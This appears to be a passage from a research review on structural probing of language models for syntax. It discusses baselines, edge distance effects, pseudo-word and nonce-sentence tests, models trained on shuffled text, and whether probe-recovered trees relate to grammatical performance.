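The usual reply is that probing should measure how easy information is to extract, not whether it is present. Hewitt and colleagues compare a document with its encrypted version. Both contain the same information about the topic, but someone without the key can use only the original. Similarly, a language model can turn a sentence into vectors from which a simple probe can read the parse tree. Usable information counts only what a limited probe can extract, so computation can increase it.

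Pimentel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2020 paper and called for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proposed a measure that depends on the amount of training data the probe gets. Under this measure, processing a sentence can add information. The attention-shaped probe of 2022 is instead limited to what one of the model's own components could compute.

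On this reply, the score left after subtracting the baseline is still meaningful, but only relative to a probe. BERT's lead over an untrained network shows that training made the tree easier for a particular kind of probe to extract from a particular amount of data. A stronger probe can shrink such a lead even if the vectors stay the same. BERT's lead over ELMo0 shrank in this way when Chen and colleagues let the probe combine words itself.

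## Which edges lie beyond the baselines

UUAS counts every edge equally, so the most common relations have the most effect on the score. In Vigneaux and colleagues' counts for the Penn Treebank, edges involving a determiner or a preposition make up about a third of all edges, while those for adverbial clauses and loosely joined clauses (parataxis) together make up only 1%. A probe that missed every edge of these two clause types would lose only about one point.

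The probe's whole lead over the chain comes from edges that span two or more positions, and any adjacent edges that the probe misses reduce that lead.

### Distance and depth

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences from an English web treebank, and checked whether the predicted trees contained each gold edge in the test sentences. For comparison, they built trees from the raw activations with no trained map, from linear distance plus noise, and from random distances.

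They used the structural probe and a variant, the polar probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024). Both probes predict distances with a linear map, but the polar probe is also trained so that the direction from one word to the other indicates the type and direction of their relation.

On the web treebank, accuracy fell as the two words moved further apart and as the head's depth in the tree increased. For heads at depth 10, the trained probes did about as well as the raw activations. A word's surprisal (how unexpected it is given the words before it) made little difference. Because these properties can overlap, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a classifier on all of them to predict which edges the polar probe would find, and distance and depth again mattered most.

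They then generated 80,000 controlled sentences from a small vocabulary and measured accuracy on the edge between a subject and its verb. The last column below shows whether the chain contains that edge.

| Sentence type | Example | Subject–verb edge in the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | *The mouse quickly and silently moves* | no |
| Prepositional phrase | *The mouse by the cat moves* | no |
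| Centre embedding | *The mouse that the cat chases moves* | only *cat–chases* |
| Right branching | *The cat believes that the mouse moves* | yes, both |

When adverbs separated the linked words, a distance of three positions was enough to lower the probe's accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The word-order chain finds none of these edges, so it misses every one that the probe recovers.

In the right-branching sentences, by contrast, the probe did worse than the chain on the edges between subjects and verbs. Every subject is next to its verb, so the chain gets all of these edges right. The probe's accuracy declined with depth and was lowest for clauses in the middle of the sentence.

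In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are also adjacent. The probes recovered this edge less often as the nesting grew deeper, and the raw activations recovered it equally well. Within a single sentence, however, the probes recovered inner pairs more often than outer ones because inner pairs are closer together, so distance affected recovery more than depth did.

### One prepositional phrase

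In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the subject is *mouse*, but *cat* is right next to the verb. The polar probe tends to link *moves* to both nouns and to miss the edge between *by* and *cat*. On sentences with one prepositional phrase like *by the cat*, it produced more wrong analyses than correct ones.

In Universal Dependencies, the sentence has five edges: *the–mouse*, *mouse–moves*, *cat–mouse*, *by–cat* and *the–cat*. A tree that links *moves* to both nouns cannot also link the nouns to each other, because the three edges would form a loop. The faulty tree therefore lacks *cat–mouse*. It also lacks *by–cat*, so it contains at most three of the five gold edges. The chain contains only two, *the–mouse* and *the–cat*. The probe can therefore make this basic error and still beat the chain, because it also finds the true subject four positions away.

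The error was somewhat less common with BERT-large. Its vector for *mouse* can reflect the later verb, unlike the vectors from Mistral and Llama, which use causal attention.

Errors were more common when the two nouns had the same grammatical number, as *mouse* and *cat* do, and when the researchers gave the verb the wrong number for its subject. The probe therefore seems to use agreement between noun and verb, which the chain does not use. But it may not need context to do this, because words like *cats* and *moves* show their number in their own forms, so a linear map could place singular nouns closer to singular verbs even with static vectors.

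The probes far outperform the linear baseline and the raw activations but remain biased towards nearby words. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes: most edges in the probe's training data are short, the model may encode syntax in a nonlinear way that a linear map distorts, and the model itself may sometimes represent the sentence wrongly. As future work, they propose training probes on more long edges, which could test the first explanation.

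They did not test an untrained network, so their results show a lead over word order and raw activations, but not how much of that lead random mixing could produce. In 2024, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on a randomly initialised model, but they reported the results only for relation types. They tested whether edges of the same type pointed in more similar directions than edges of different types. The probe scored 95% on trained models and 50%, which is chance, on the random one. The random score is surprisingly low, since a linear classifier on a fully random multilingual BERT labelled 58.4% of English words correctly. It may partly reflect how hard the polar probe is to train on random vectors.

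### Accuracy by relation

Vigneaux and colleagues trained structural probes on five models and calculated the share of gold edges the probes recovered for each of 42 relations. Peak UUAS over all relations ranged from 76.2% for ModernBERT to 81.5% for BERT-base. The researchers reported no chain baseline or untrained network. The chain baseline scores 48.9% on the test section of the same treebank, which suggests that the probes lead it by roughly 27 to 33 points. The probes' lead over an untrained network would probably be smaller, since a random recurrent layer reached 59.8% on that section.

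The easiest relations include passive auxiliaries, *there* in *there is*, and fixed expressions such as *as well as*. Copulas and adjectives score somewhat lower, followed by coordinated words and relative clauses, with parataxis and adverbial clauses at the bottom. Frequency does not explain this order. Adverbial clauses and passive auxiliaries are about equally common in the development section (293 and 286 edges), yet their scores are at opposite ends of the range.

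A relation can have a high score but only a small lead over the chain. At least 90% of the edges in fixed expressions join adjacent words. The chain already recovers them, so the probe can beat it there by at most 10 points. Adverbial clauses often attach to a verb many words away, so the chain probably finds few of those edges. If so, even a low probe score on that relation is almost entirely a lead over the chain.

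#### The decline with distance

Averaged over relations, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words and then levelled off in all five models. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to each relation at each layer:

accuracy at distance δ = a + b · ln δ

When b is negative, each doubling of the distance reduces recovery by the same amount, so going from one position to two has the same effect as going from five to ten. The curve fitted negation, copulas and auxiliaries almost perfectly. Across all relations and layers, the median share of variance it explained ranged from 59% for DeBERTa-v3 to 78% for BERT-base. Deeper layers were more likely to recover long edges.

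Clausal complements are an exception. In *I think he needs cookies*, *needs* attaches to *think*. These edges span the widest range of distances of any relation, yet BERT-base's accuracy hardly changed with distance. The chain could not produce this result, and neither could a random recurrent network, which quickly loses information about earlier words. Static vectors might, because their predicted distances ignore position and clausal complements in newspaper text often attach to a few verbs such as *said*. Testing static vectors on this relation alone would show how much of the score comes from word identity.

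#### Distance and head diversity

Vigneaux and colleagues then used a regression to predict each relation's score from three properties: the mean of the logarithm of its distances, the spread of those logarithms, and the diversity of its head words. Relations with more edges counted for more. For BERT-base, the result was

score = 1.045 − 0.252 · mean log distance + 0.163 · spread − 0.082 · head diversity

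These three properties explained 74% of the variance between relations. The other models gave similar results:

| Model | Peak UUAS (%) | Variance explained (%) | Mean log distance | Spread | Head diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 | 74 | −0.252 | +0.163 | −0.082 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 78.8 | 61 | −0.226 | +0.186 | −0.067 |
| GPT-J | 78.3 | 75 | −0.193 | +0.125 | −0.069 |
| GPT-2 | 77.6 | 74 | −0.218 | +0.143 | −0.076 |
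| ModernBERT | 76.2 | 70 | −0.216 | +0.103 | −0.056 |

If all distances for a relation doubled, the mean log distance would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69, and the spread would stay the same. For BERT-base, the predicted score would fall by 0.252 × 0.69, or about 17 percentage points. The coefficient for spread is positive, so if two relations have the same mean, the one with more varied distances tends to score higher. Vigneaux and colleagues attribute this to that relation having more short edges, which are easier to recover. The effect of spread is the least certain of the three, and it was not statistically significant in ModernBERT.

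Head diversity is measured by similarity-aware entropy. Ordinary entropy measures how hard it is to guess which word will occur, and it treats all words as equally different. If a relation has four equally common heads, its entropy is 2 bits, whether the heads are *say*, *state*, *claim* and *report* or *say*, *table*, *green* and *seven*. Similarity-aware entropy is lower for the first set because its words are close in meaning. The formula is

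H = − sum over heads x of p(x) · log₂ [ sum over heads y of Z(x, y) · p(y) ]

where p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have x as their head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity between x and y, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. The inner sum is the average similarity between x and a head drawn at random. With four equally common and completely unrelated heads, the inner sum is 1/4 for each word, so H is 2 bits, the same as ordinary entropy. If the heads form two pairs of perfect synonyms, the inner sum is 1/2 and H is 1 bit. If all four are synonyms, H is 0.

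Vigneaux and colleagues calculated similarity from fastText's static embeddings, but using BERT's contextual vectors instead barely changed the results. One additional bit of head diversity lowered BERT-base's predicted score by about 8 points, while the diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

They interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on abstraction, since a fully abstract representation of the object relation, for example, would work equally well for any verb. But word identity could produce the same pattern. Even with static vectors, a linear map can easily place a dependent near a small group of similar heads, while placing it near a varied group is harder. The regression cannot separate the two explanations because it predicts the probe's total score, not its improvement over a baseline. Running it on the difference between BERT's scores and an untrained network's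 would be more informative.

### Sentences made of pseudo-words

Word meaning could also explain part of the remainder. In *The dog chased the ball*, a model might associate *chased* with *ball* because dogs often chase balls, and a probe could recover the edge from that association without any representation of grammar. Direct tests of probes on nonsensical sentences have had mixed results, although the weak effect of surprisal suggests that probes should cope well with them.

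Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on ordinary sentences from an English web treebank. They then tested the probes on versions of the treebank's test sentences in which they had replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudo-words of the same grammatical category. Pseudo-words look like English but mean nothing, like the invented words in Lewis Carroll's *Jabberwocky*. Adding regular English endings to a list of them gave 1,361 forms. The gold tree stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have scored as well as on the original sentences.

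All the trained models scored lower. With a probe trained on a parser's loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of fastText vectors combined with position vectors.

The ordinary structural probe, scored on distance correlation, kept much less of its lead. BERT's lead over a baseline that chooses a tree from sentence length alone fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the chain's 0.584. The chain and the sentence-length baseline do not use the words, so their scores did not change.

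Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that existing probes use semantic cues and do not isolate syntax, but they do not say how much syntax the models encode. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may learn to rely on meaning even if the vectors encode grammar separately. Training the probe on pseudo-word sentences would be a fairer test, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too few pseudo-words to do so. Later work has not always controlled for semantic cues. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which uses structural probes to trace how BERT builds syntactic trees across its layers, acknowledges that these cues may influence its results and suggests using *Jabberwocky* sentences in future research.

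### Nonce sentences made of real words

Arps and colleagues made nonsensical sentences by replacing content words with others that occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to their head and the same kinds of dependents. They also adjusted word forms and articles to keep the sentences grammatical. For example, *New training Centre is excellent* became *Extensive vacation temperature is amazing*. In English, the procedure replaced 38% of all tokens, including 59% of verbs. On average, two annotators judged 78% of a sample of the English sentences to be grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method that matched only parts of speech and word forms.

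DepProbe, trained on ordinary sentences, lost relatively little accuracy on the nonce versions. English UAS fell by 3.8 points for multilingual BERT and 5.5 for mGPT, a left-to-right multilingual model. Arps and colleagues also tested their baselines on the nonce sentences, so the remainder can be recalculated. The table compares the middle layers of multilingual BERT with its input layer.

| Language | Middle layers, ordinary / nonce UAS (%) | Input layer, ordinary / nonce UAS (%) | Lead on ordinary sentences | Lead on nonce sentences |
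|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 / 55.8 | 43.3 / 37.5 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| English | 74.2 / 70.4 | 45.6 / 42.1 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| French | 76.0 / 71.6 | 48.2 / 45.2 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| German | 84.4 / 81.0 | 49.7 / 44.2 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 / 72.2 | 46.6 / 43.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |

The lead barely changes, falling by at most 1.5 points and growing by 2.1 in German. In English, the lead over random layers on trained embeddings is also nearly the same, at 32.3 points on ordinary sentences and 31.5 on nonce ones.

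The input layer loses almost as much as the middle layers, even though it contains no context. Much of the middle layers' loss may therefore have little to do with how much sense the words make together. Some nonce sentences are ungrammatical, which could lower both scores, and some replacements may be words that the probe handles less well in any sentence.

This is good evidence that most of multilingual BERT's remainder does not depend on plausible combinations of words. It is weaker evidence about word identity, because the procedure puts each word in a role it already has elsewhere in the treebank. A noun that is often a subject can still be recognised as a likely subject. Subtracting the input layer's score controls for much of this information.

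mGPT lost more UAS than multilingual BERT in all five languages, with the largest drop in Arabic, at 12.6 points compared with 7.3. Arps and colleagues attribute this to mGPT's one-sided context, since the surrounding grammar matters more when a word's usual companions are missing. They tested no baselines built from mGPT itself, so its remainder on nonce sentences is unknown.

### Why pseudo-words lower scores more

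The most likely reason for the difference is that pseudo-words remove more information than nonce sentences do. A pseudo-word probably never appeared in a language model's training data, so the model has to infer the word's category from its ending and context. A nonce sentence makes no sense as a whole, but the model has already learned how each of its words is normally used.

The rules for replacing words also affect the scores. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell matched only grammatical categories, while Arps and colleagues also matched each word's relations to its head and dependents. When Arps and colleagues dropped this extra requirement, multilingual BERT's English UAS fell from 70.4% to 66.0%, which increased the total loss compared with ordinary sentences from 3.8 points to 8.2. In German, UAS fell by only another 1.3 points.

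Another possible cause is how each study handled words that the model splits into pieces. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the vector of the first piece, while Arps and colleagues averaged the vectors of all pieces. Models often split unfamiliar words, and the grammatical ending may be in a later piece. BERT can pass information about the ending back to the first piece, but GPT-2 cannot, which may partly explain why GPT-2 fell below the chain. The studies also used different models, probes and metrics, so the 15.4-point and 3.8-point losses are not directly comparable.

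An earlier experiment comes closer to the fairer test that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had in mind, because its probes were also trained on altered sentences. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) replaced up to two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank, including function words, with real words from similar syntactic contexts. One probe received the vectors of two words and predicted the type of the smallest phrase containing both. With RoBERTa's vectors, its accuracy fell from 84.4% on ordinary text to 73.7% when two thirds of the words were replaced in both training and testing. The gap between RoBERTa and a BERT with trained embeddings and random layers hardly changed, from 26.5 points to 25.2.

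The lead shrank more, from 38.7 points to 31.3, when the probe had to identify the type of the shortest phrase around each word and the word's place in that phrase. Some of this drop may be due to the semantic cues that the replacements removed, but replacing so many words probably also made some sentences ungrammatical.

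## Whether the remainder shows learned syntax

When a probe on a trained model beats every baseline, researchers often conclude that the model learned syntax. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Training put the extra information into the word vectors.
- The information is syntactic.
- The model uses it to predict words.

A comparison with an untrained network tests only the effect of training. Multilingual BERT's lead of 20 to 28 points over random layers shows that training made trees easier to extract, but this could simply reflect a better record of which words are nearby. The nonce-sentence experiments help test whether the information is syntactic, because they break up plausible word combinations while keeping the tree. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to relate it to the model's predictions, ideally by changing the vectors and observing how the predictions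 change.

### The case for learned syntax

Manning, Clark and colleagues argued in *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (2020) that a model learns to represent sentence structure because structure helps it predict words. In self-supervised training, the answers come from the text itself, such as a hidden word that the model has to guess. The group included the developers of the structural probe and the researchers who studied BERT's attention heads.

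Probes provide the main evidence that the remainder shows learned syntax. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) lay out the reasoning in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, though they dispute the conclusion. A simple probe handles each word's vector separately, so any relation between words that it recovers must already be in the vectors.

The order of the layers seems to support this. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested BERT on eight tasks and found that earlier layers matter most for parts of speech and later layers for more complex tasks, the same order in which traditional language software performed these steps. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* that Tenney and his co-authors took this to mean that BERT had learned syntactic and semantic abstractions, not just complex statistics about which words occur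 together.

### A record of nearby words

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose a simpler explanation, which they call the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. A trained model may store these identities in each word's vector, and the probe could then learn from the treebank how to predict syntax from them.

To measure how much the vectors record, they trained small classifiers on an English web treebank. Each classifier took one word's vector and predicted the word at a fixed position nearby, out of 8,282 possibilities. The table shows percent accuracy for words two or three positions away, averaged over the left and right sides.

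| Word to name | ELMo, input layer | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, layer 2 | BERT-base, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 85.0 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 84.8 (input) |
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 62.3 (layer 3) |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 34.9 | 51.2 (layer 2) |
| Two positions away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 15.9 | 24.2 (layer 6) |
| Three positions away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 14.7 (layer 5) |

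The classifier correctly identifies the next word from a single BERT vector more than 60% of the time. At the input layer, its accuracy is about 12%, which reflects only what usually follows a given word. The results probably understate what a tree probe could use, since a wrong but similar answer, such as another form of the same verb, would often be just as useful.

A structural probe could build trees from such a record. In *the morning flight through Denver*, both *the* and *morning* attach to *flight*. Suppose the probe's map B adds one unit of squared distance for each position between two words, as in the chain, and has one extra axis. On that axis an article gets 3, a noun gets 1, and any word right before a noun loses 1. This puts *the* at 2, *morning* at 0 and *flight* at 1. The squared distances are then 2 for *morning–flight*, 3 for *the–flight* and 5 for *the–morning*, so the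 minimum spanning tree contains both gold edges. BERT would have to record only each word, its position and the word after it. The probe could learn from the treebank that the last noun in such a phrase is the head.

The same account can explain why part-of-speech probes peak in earlier layers than parsing probes. Adjacent words are easiest to recover from BERT's layers 2 and 3, and more distant words from layers 5 and 6. Part-of-speech tagging depends mostly on a word and its neighbours, while parsing also depends on words further away. Each task would then peak where the relevant words are easiest to recover, even if no layer represents syntax. Kunz and Kuhlmann also suggest that BERT may beat ELMo on syntax probes because its embeddings encode the context more exactly.

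#### Why a random network is a weak control

A random network also mixes neighbouring words into each vector, but Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that it may not control for this explanation, because it may not store the same context as the trained network, or store it as well. Training could compress the neighbours more efficiently or keep more useful ones, and a probe would then recover trees better from the trained network even if that network didn't represent syntax.

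The objection is strongest for transformers. Attention in an untrained BERT is nearly uniform, so its vectors contain little information about which word comes next. Trained BERT could therefore outperform random layers largely because its vectors contain more information about neighbouring words.

A more exact record of neighbouring words is a weaker explanation of the remainder for recurrent networks. Zhang and Bowman's trained LSTMs recorded neighbours less exactly than their untrained LSTM, yet did better at supertagging. If the same holds for ELMo, a more exact record cannot explain its 17-point lead over Proj0, though a more useful selection of context still could.

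Long edges are also hard to explain by information about neighbouring words. Accuracy at identifying a word drops to about 15% only three positions away, while BERT-base recovers clausal complements almost equally well at short and long distances. This information could still help indirectly, for example if *that* before a verb marks it as part of a subordinate clause. A better control would give the probe the surrounding words' static vectors and positions, and use conditional probing to measure what BERT adds.

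#### Probes with little data

Kunz and Kuhlmann trained one classifier to label edges and another to decide whether one word is the head of another. BERT's input layer did better than layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples for labels and 512 for edges. If BERT encoded trees directly, its middle layers should have their largest advantage over the input layer when the probe has little training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the probe first learns simple rules about words such as *the*, which are easier to recognise at the input layer.

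These training sets are extremely small, since 1,024 dependencies come from only about 80 sentences. With about 500 sentences, Zhang and Bowman's language model already outperformed their untrained network by 22 points. The reversal shows that very small training sets favour word identity, but it is weak evidence about probes trained on a full treebank.

Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that no existing baseline can rule out the context-only hypothesis, and that probably none can until researchers fully understand what the vectors contain. A baseline that includes the neighbouring words would not meet this demanding standard, but it would show how much of the remainder the hypothesis could explain.

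### Models trained on shuffled text

Researchers can also test what training contributes by changing the training text. Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order. In some versions, they kept runs of two, three or four words intact. For another, they drew words at random according to their frequency, so the words in a sentence were unrelated except within multi-word names, which stayed whole.

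They then trained dependency probes on ordinary sentences from the Penn Treebank. The table shows UAS for a linear probe and for one with hidden layers, averaged over three models of each kind. The last column comes from a test without a probe and shows how often the model prefers the correct singular or plural verb when another noun stands between the subject and the verb. Guessing would score 50%.

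| Training text | UAS, linear probe (%) | UAS, probe with hidden layers (%) | Verb agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 66.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, runs of four intact | 66.5 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled, runs of three intact | 66.1 | 85.9 | 64.6 |
| Shuffled, runs of two intact | 64.7 | 84.7 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled word by word | 57.2 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 57.3 | 80.1 | 65.4 |

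Shuffling every word lowers the linear probe's score by only 9.3 points. Keeping pairs of words together recovers about four fifths of that loss, although scores for models of the same kind vary by two or three points. The model given randomly drawn words scores as well as the one given shuffled sentences, so information about which words share a sentence seems to add nothing to tree recovery. On these figures, most of the benefit of natural word order comes from very short sequences.

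Part of the high scores comes from the probe. When Sinha and colleagues used a full parser with its own recurrent layers, UAS was 95.4% for the natural-order model and 95.9% for the fully shuffled model. A parser that strong can learn English syntax from the treebank alone. Sinha and colleagues give no tree score for a RoBERTa with random weights, so the table does not show how much pretraining of any kind adds.

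#### Why shuffled models still encode word order

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained on shuffled text still learns something about word order. They trained a linear classifier to predict which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence from the words' final-layer vectors. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the model trained on natural word order, 71.8% for the one trained on fully shuffled text and 50.2% for one without position vectors. A linear regression that predicted a word's position explained 68%, 60% and 3% of the variance for the same models, in that order.

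The main reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before RoBERTa split the rare ones into pieces. The pieces of a word stayed together in the right order, which made it useful for the model to learn which positions are adjacent. Shuffling also leaves some original word pairs intact by chance, especially in short sentences. Ravishankar and colleagues trained smaller models on text shuffled after the splitting, and these still learned a little about position, apparently because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

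The shuffled models therefore don't isolate the effect of training without word order. Ravishankar and colleagues also suspect that these models nearly match the original on edges between neighbouring words but do worse on longer edges. If so, the overall score understates the loss from shuffling, because short edges are the most common.

#### A conflicting result

Vigneaux and colleagues found near-random UUAS for the version of RoBERTa shuffled word by word. This version scored between 8.4% and 9.3% at all 13 points they tested, from the input layer to the last. They conclude that statistics about which words share a sentence cannot produce the patterns they found in BERT and the other models.

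However, these scores are implausibly low. Probes do much better on static vectors, and even on a multilingual BERT with random weights. Training on shuffled text should not leave a model with less usable information than random weights. The results of Ravishankar and colleagues make it unlikely that useless position vectors explain part of the shortfall.

Sinha and colleagues' linear probe also reached 57.2% with the same kind of model and the same treebank. Their probe is more like a parser than a structural probe is, which could explain a large difference but is unlikely to explain a drop to chance.

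A technical problem therefore seems more likely than a real absence of information. Some vectors may belong to the wrong words, or the probe may have failed to learn and predicted nearly the same distance for every pair. Either fault would produce roughly random trees. Vigneaux and colleagues' code worked on five other models, but they did not test an ordinary RoBERTa, and they trained only one probe at each point. A replication should:

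1. Run the same code on an ordinary RoBERTa and on one with random weights.
2. Check that a classifier can name each word from the vector assigned to it. Kunz and Kuhlmann's classifiers managed this for about 85% of words at the input layer.
3. Compare the probe's loss with the loss from predicting a single constant distance for all pairs.
4. Repeat the training with different learning rates and starting weights, and on the other shuffled models that Sinha and colleagues trained.

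Until someone runs these checks, the result is poor evidence that tree recovery depends entirely on natural word order.

### Whether models use the trees

The table from Sinha and colleagues also shows that, with runs of four words intact, the linear probe recovers trees exactly as well as with natural order, but accuracy on verb agreement falls from 91.2% to 66.9%. The information the probe extracts is evidently not enough for the model to choose the right verb.

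In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether tree scores are related to grammatical ability across 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, as in *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. A model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

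One study trained three probes on the Penn Treebank: a structural probe, a variant of it and a probe that predicts each word's head. To reduce the influence of word identity, it subtracted the input embeddings from each layer's vectors. It then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones, and tested whether models from which the probes recovered more accurate trees also judged more pairs correctly.

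The models' probe scores were almost unrelated to their BLiMP accuracy. A model whose UUAS was 10 points higher had a predicted BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Structural probe scores explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, and scores from the head-predicting probe explained none.

A model with richer vectors might do well on both tree recovery and grammar without using trees, so Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe. It predicted the distance between the static GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech, which requires no syntax. When they included its scores in the analysis, they found no clear link between tree recovery and grammar performance.

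The one exception was anaphor agreement, the phenomenon in the example with *themselves*, where the structural probe's scores explained about 27% of the variation and the variant's about 36%. Agarwal and colleagues treat this result with caution because the scores of the control probe, which has nothing to do with grammar, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms such as *broke* and *broken*. With so many comparisons, some relations may appear by chance.

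A whole-tree score includes many edges that are irrelevant to the grammatical point being tested, which could hide a real relation. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also checked single edges, such as the one between subject and verb, in four difficult test sets. In three of them, whether a model found the edge matched whether it judged the pair correctly in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated outcomes that each occur half the time would match about as often. Comparing whole trees within each model gave a similar result. Only 8 of the 67 test sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they judged correctly.

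These results are good evidence that a tree score is a poor measure of how well a model handles grammar, but they do not show that models leave the structure probes find unused. A model could use the subject–verb edge in a form the probe misses, or represent the edge correctly and then fail for another reason, such as a bias toward more common words.

#### Changing the vectors

Interventions test more directly whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. For example, in *The woman by the window is*, the kind of sentence Timkey and Linzen used, a researcher could change the vectors in a middle layer until the probe links *is* to *window* instead of *woman*, and then let the remaining layers run as usual. If the model relies on that information, *dusty* should become more likely as the next word and *amused* less likely.

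Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used probes to intervene on models in *What if This Modified That?* According to Agarwal and colleagues, these interventions can affect a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects are not consistent across models or probes.

Such mixed results are hard to interpret. If the predictions stay the same, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Timkey and Linzen suggest for GPT-2, and if they change, the edit may have altered something besides the tree, such as the identity of a word. Comparing the edit with random changes of the same size would help rule out general damage.

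Interventions have given clearer results for single grammatical features. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) describes a study in which Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024) located a mechanism for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B. When they pushed the model's internal activity on Spanish sentences in the direction it takes for English ones, the verb's predicted number flipped. This shows that the model uses a particular direction for grammatical number, but not that it uses a whole parse tree.

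### How trees build up across layers

If a model builds trees for its own use, the order in which their parts appear could help show how it builds them. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tracked this order in BERT-base and BERT-large, using 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences with automatically produced parse trees. The study separated edges inside phrases, such as the subject, from edges that connect the main verb to its direct dependents.

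For each layer ℓ, the researchers trained a structural probe on a weighted average of all vectors up to that layer. They then calculated when each part of the tree typically appears:

expected layer = sum over layers of ℓ × gain(ℓ) / sum over layers of gain(ℓ)

Here gain(ℓ) is the increase in UUAS from layer ℓ − 1 to layer ℓ. If UUAS is 40% at the input, 60% after the first layer and 70% from the second layer on, the gains are 20 and 10 points and the expected layer is (20 × 1 + 10 × 2)/30, or about 1.3. This calculation includes only gains over the input layer, not what the probe already recovers there.

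In both BERT models, edges inside phrases appeared in earlier layers than the main verb's edges, as if the models built the tree from the bottom up. In GPT-2, both kinds of edge appeared at about the same depth.

The order in BERT fits both learned syntax and the context-only hypothesis. Edges inside a phrase tend to be short, and BERT's encoding of adjacent words peaks several layers before its encoding of more distant words. Comparing edges inside phrases with edges of the same length at the main verb would help distinguish the two explanations.

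The study also relates timing to grammatical errors, using 1,000 sentence pairs such as *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes* and its counterpart with *avoids*. In the pairs that BERT-base got wrong, the main verb's edges tended to appear earlier than usual, while in those that BERT-large got wrong they appeared later. The researchers infer that there is a best time to connect the verb to its dependents. But BERT-base made only 16 errors and BERT-large 17, and the timing shifts in opposite directions in the two models, so this is weak evidence that timing affects the predictions.

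### What the wider literature reports

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. This figure covers every kind of syntactic probing, including tests for parts of speech, which word identity alone predicts very well. It also relies on each study's own conclusion, whatever baselines that study used. Graichen and colleagues add that studies with positive results may be more likely to be published.

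They nevertheless conclude, partly from evidence other than probes, that the models have learned a good deal of syntax. Models average 72% on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model matches or beats people on 7 of 11 types of grammatical contrast. These results support the view that models use some kind of grammatical information, even if probe scores do not measure it well.

There is much less evidence on how models use syntax. Graichen and colleagues found that 81% of the methods are purely observational, meaning that researchers measured a model without changing anything inside it. Probing success rates were also similar across grammatical phenomena, although the models' performance on those phenomena varied widely. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' finding that a probe's success does not reliably indicate how well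 a model represents or uses syntax.
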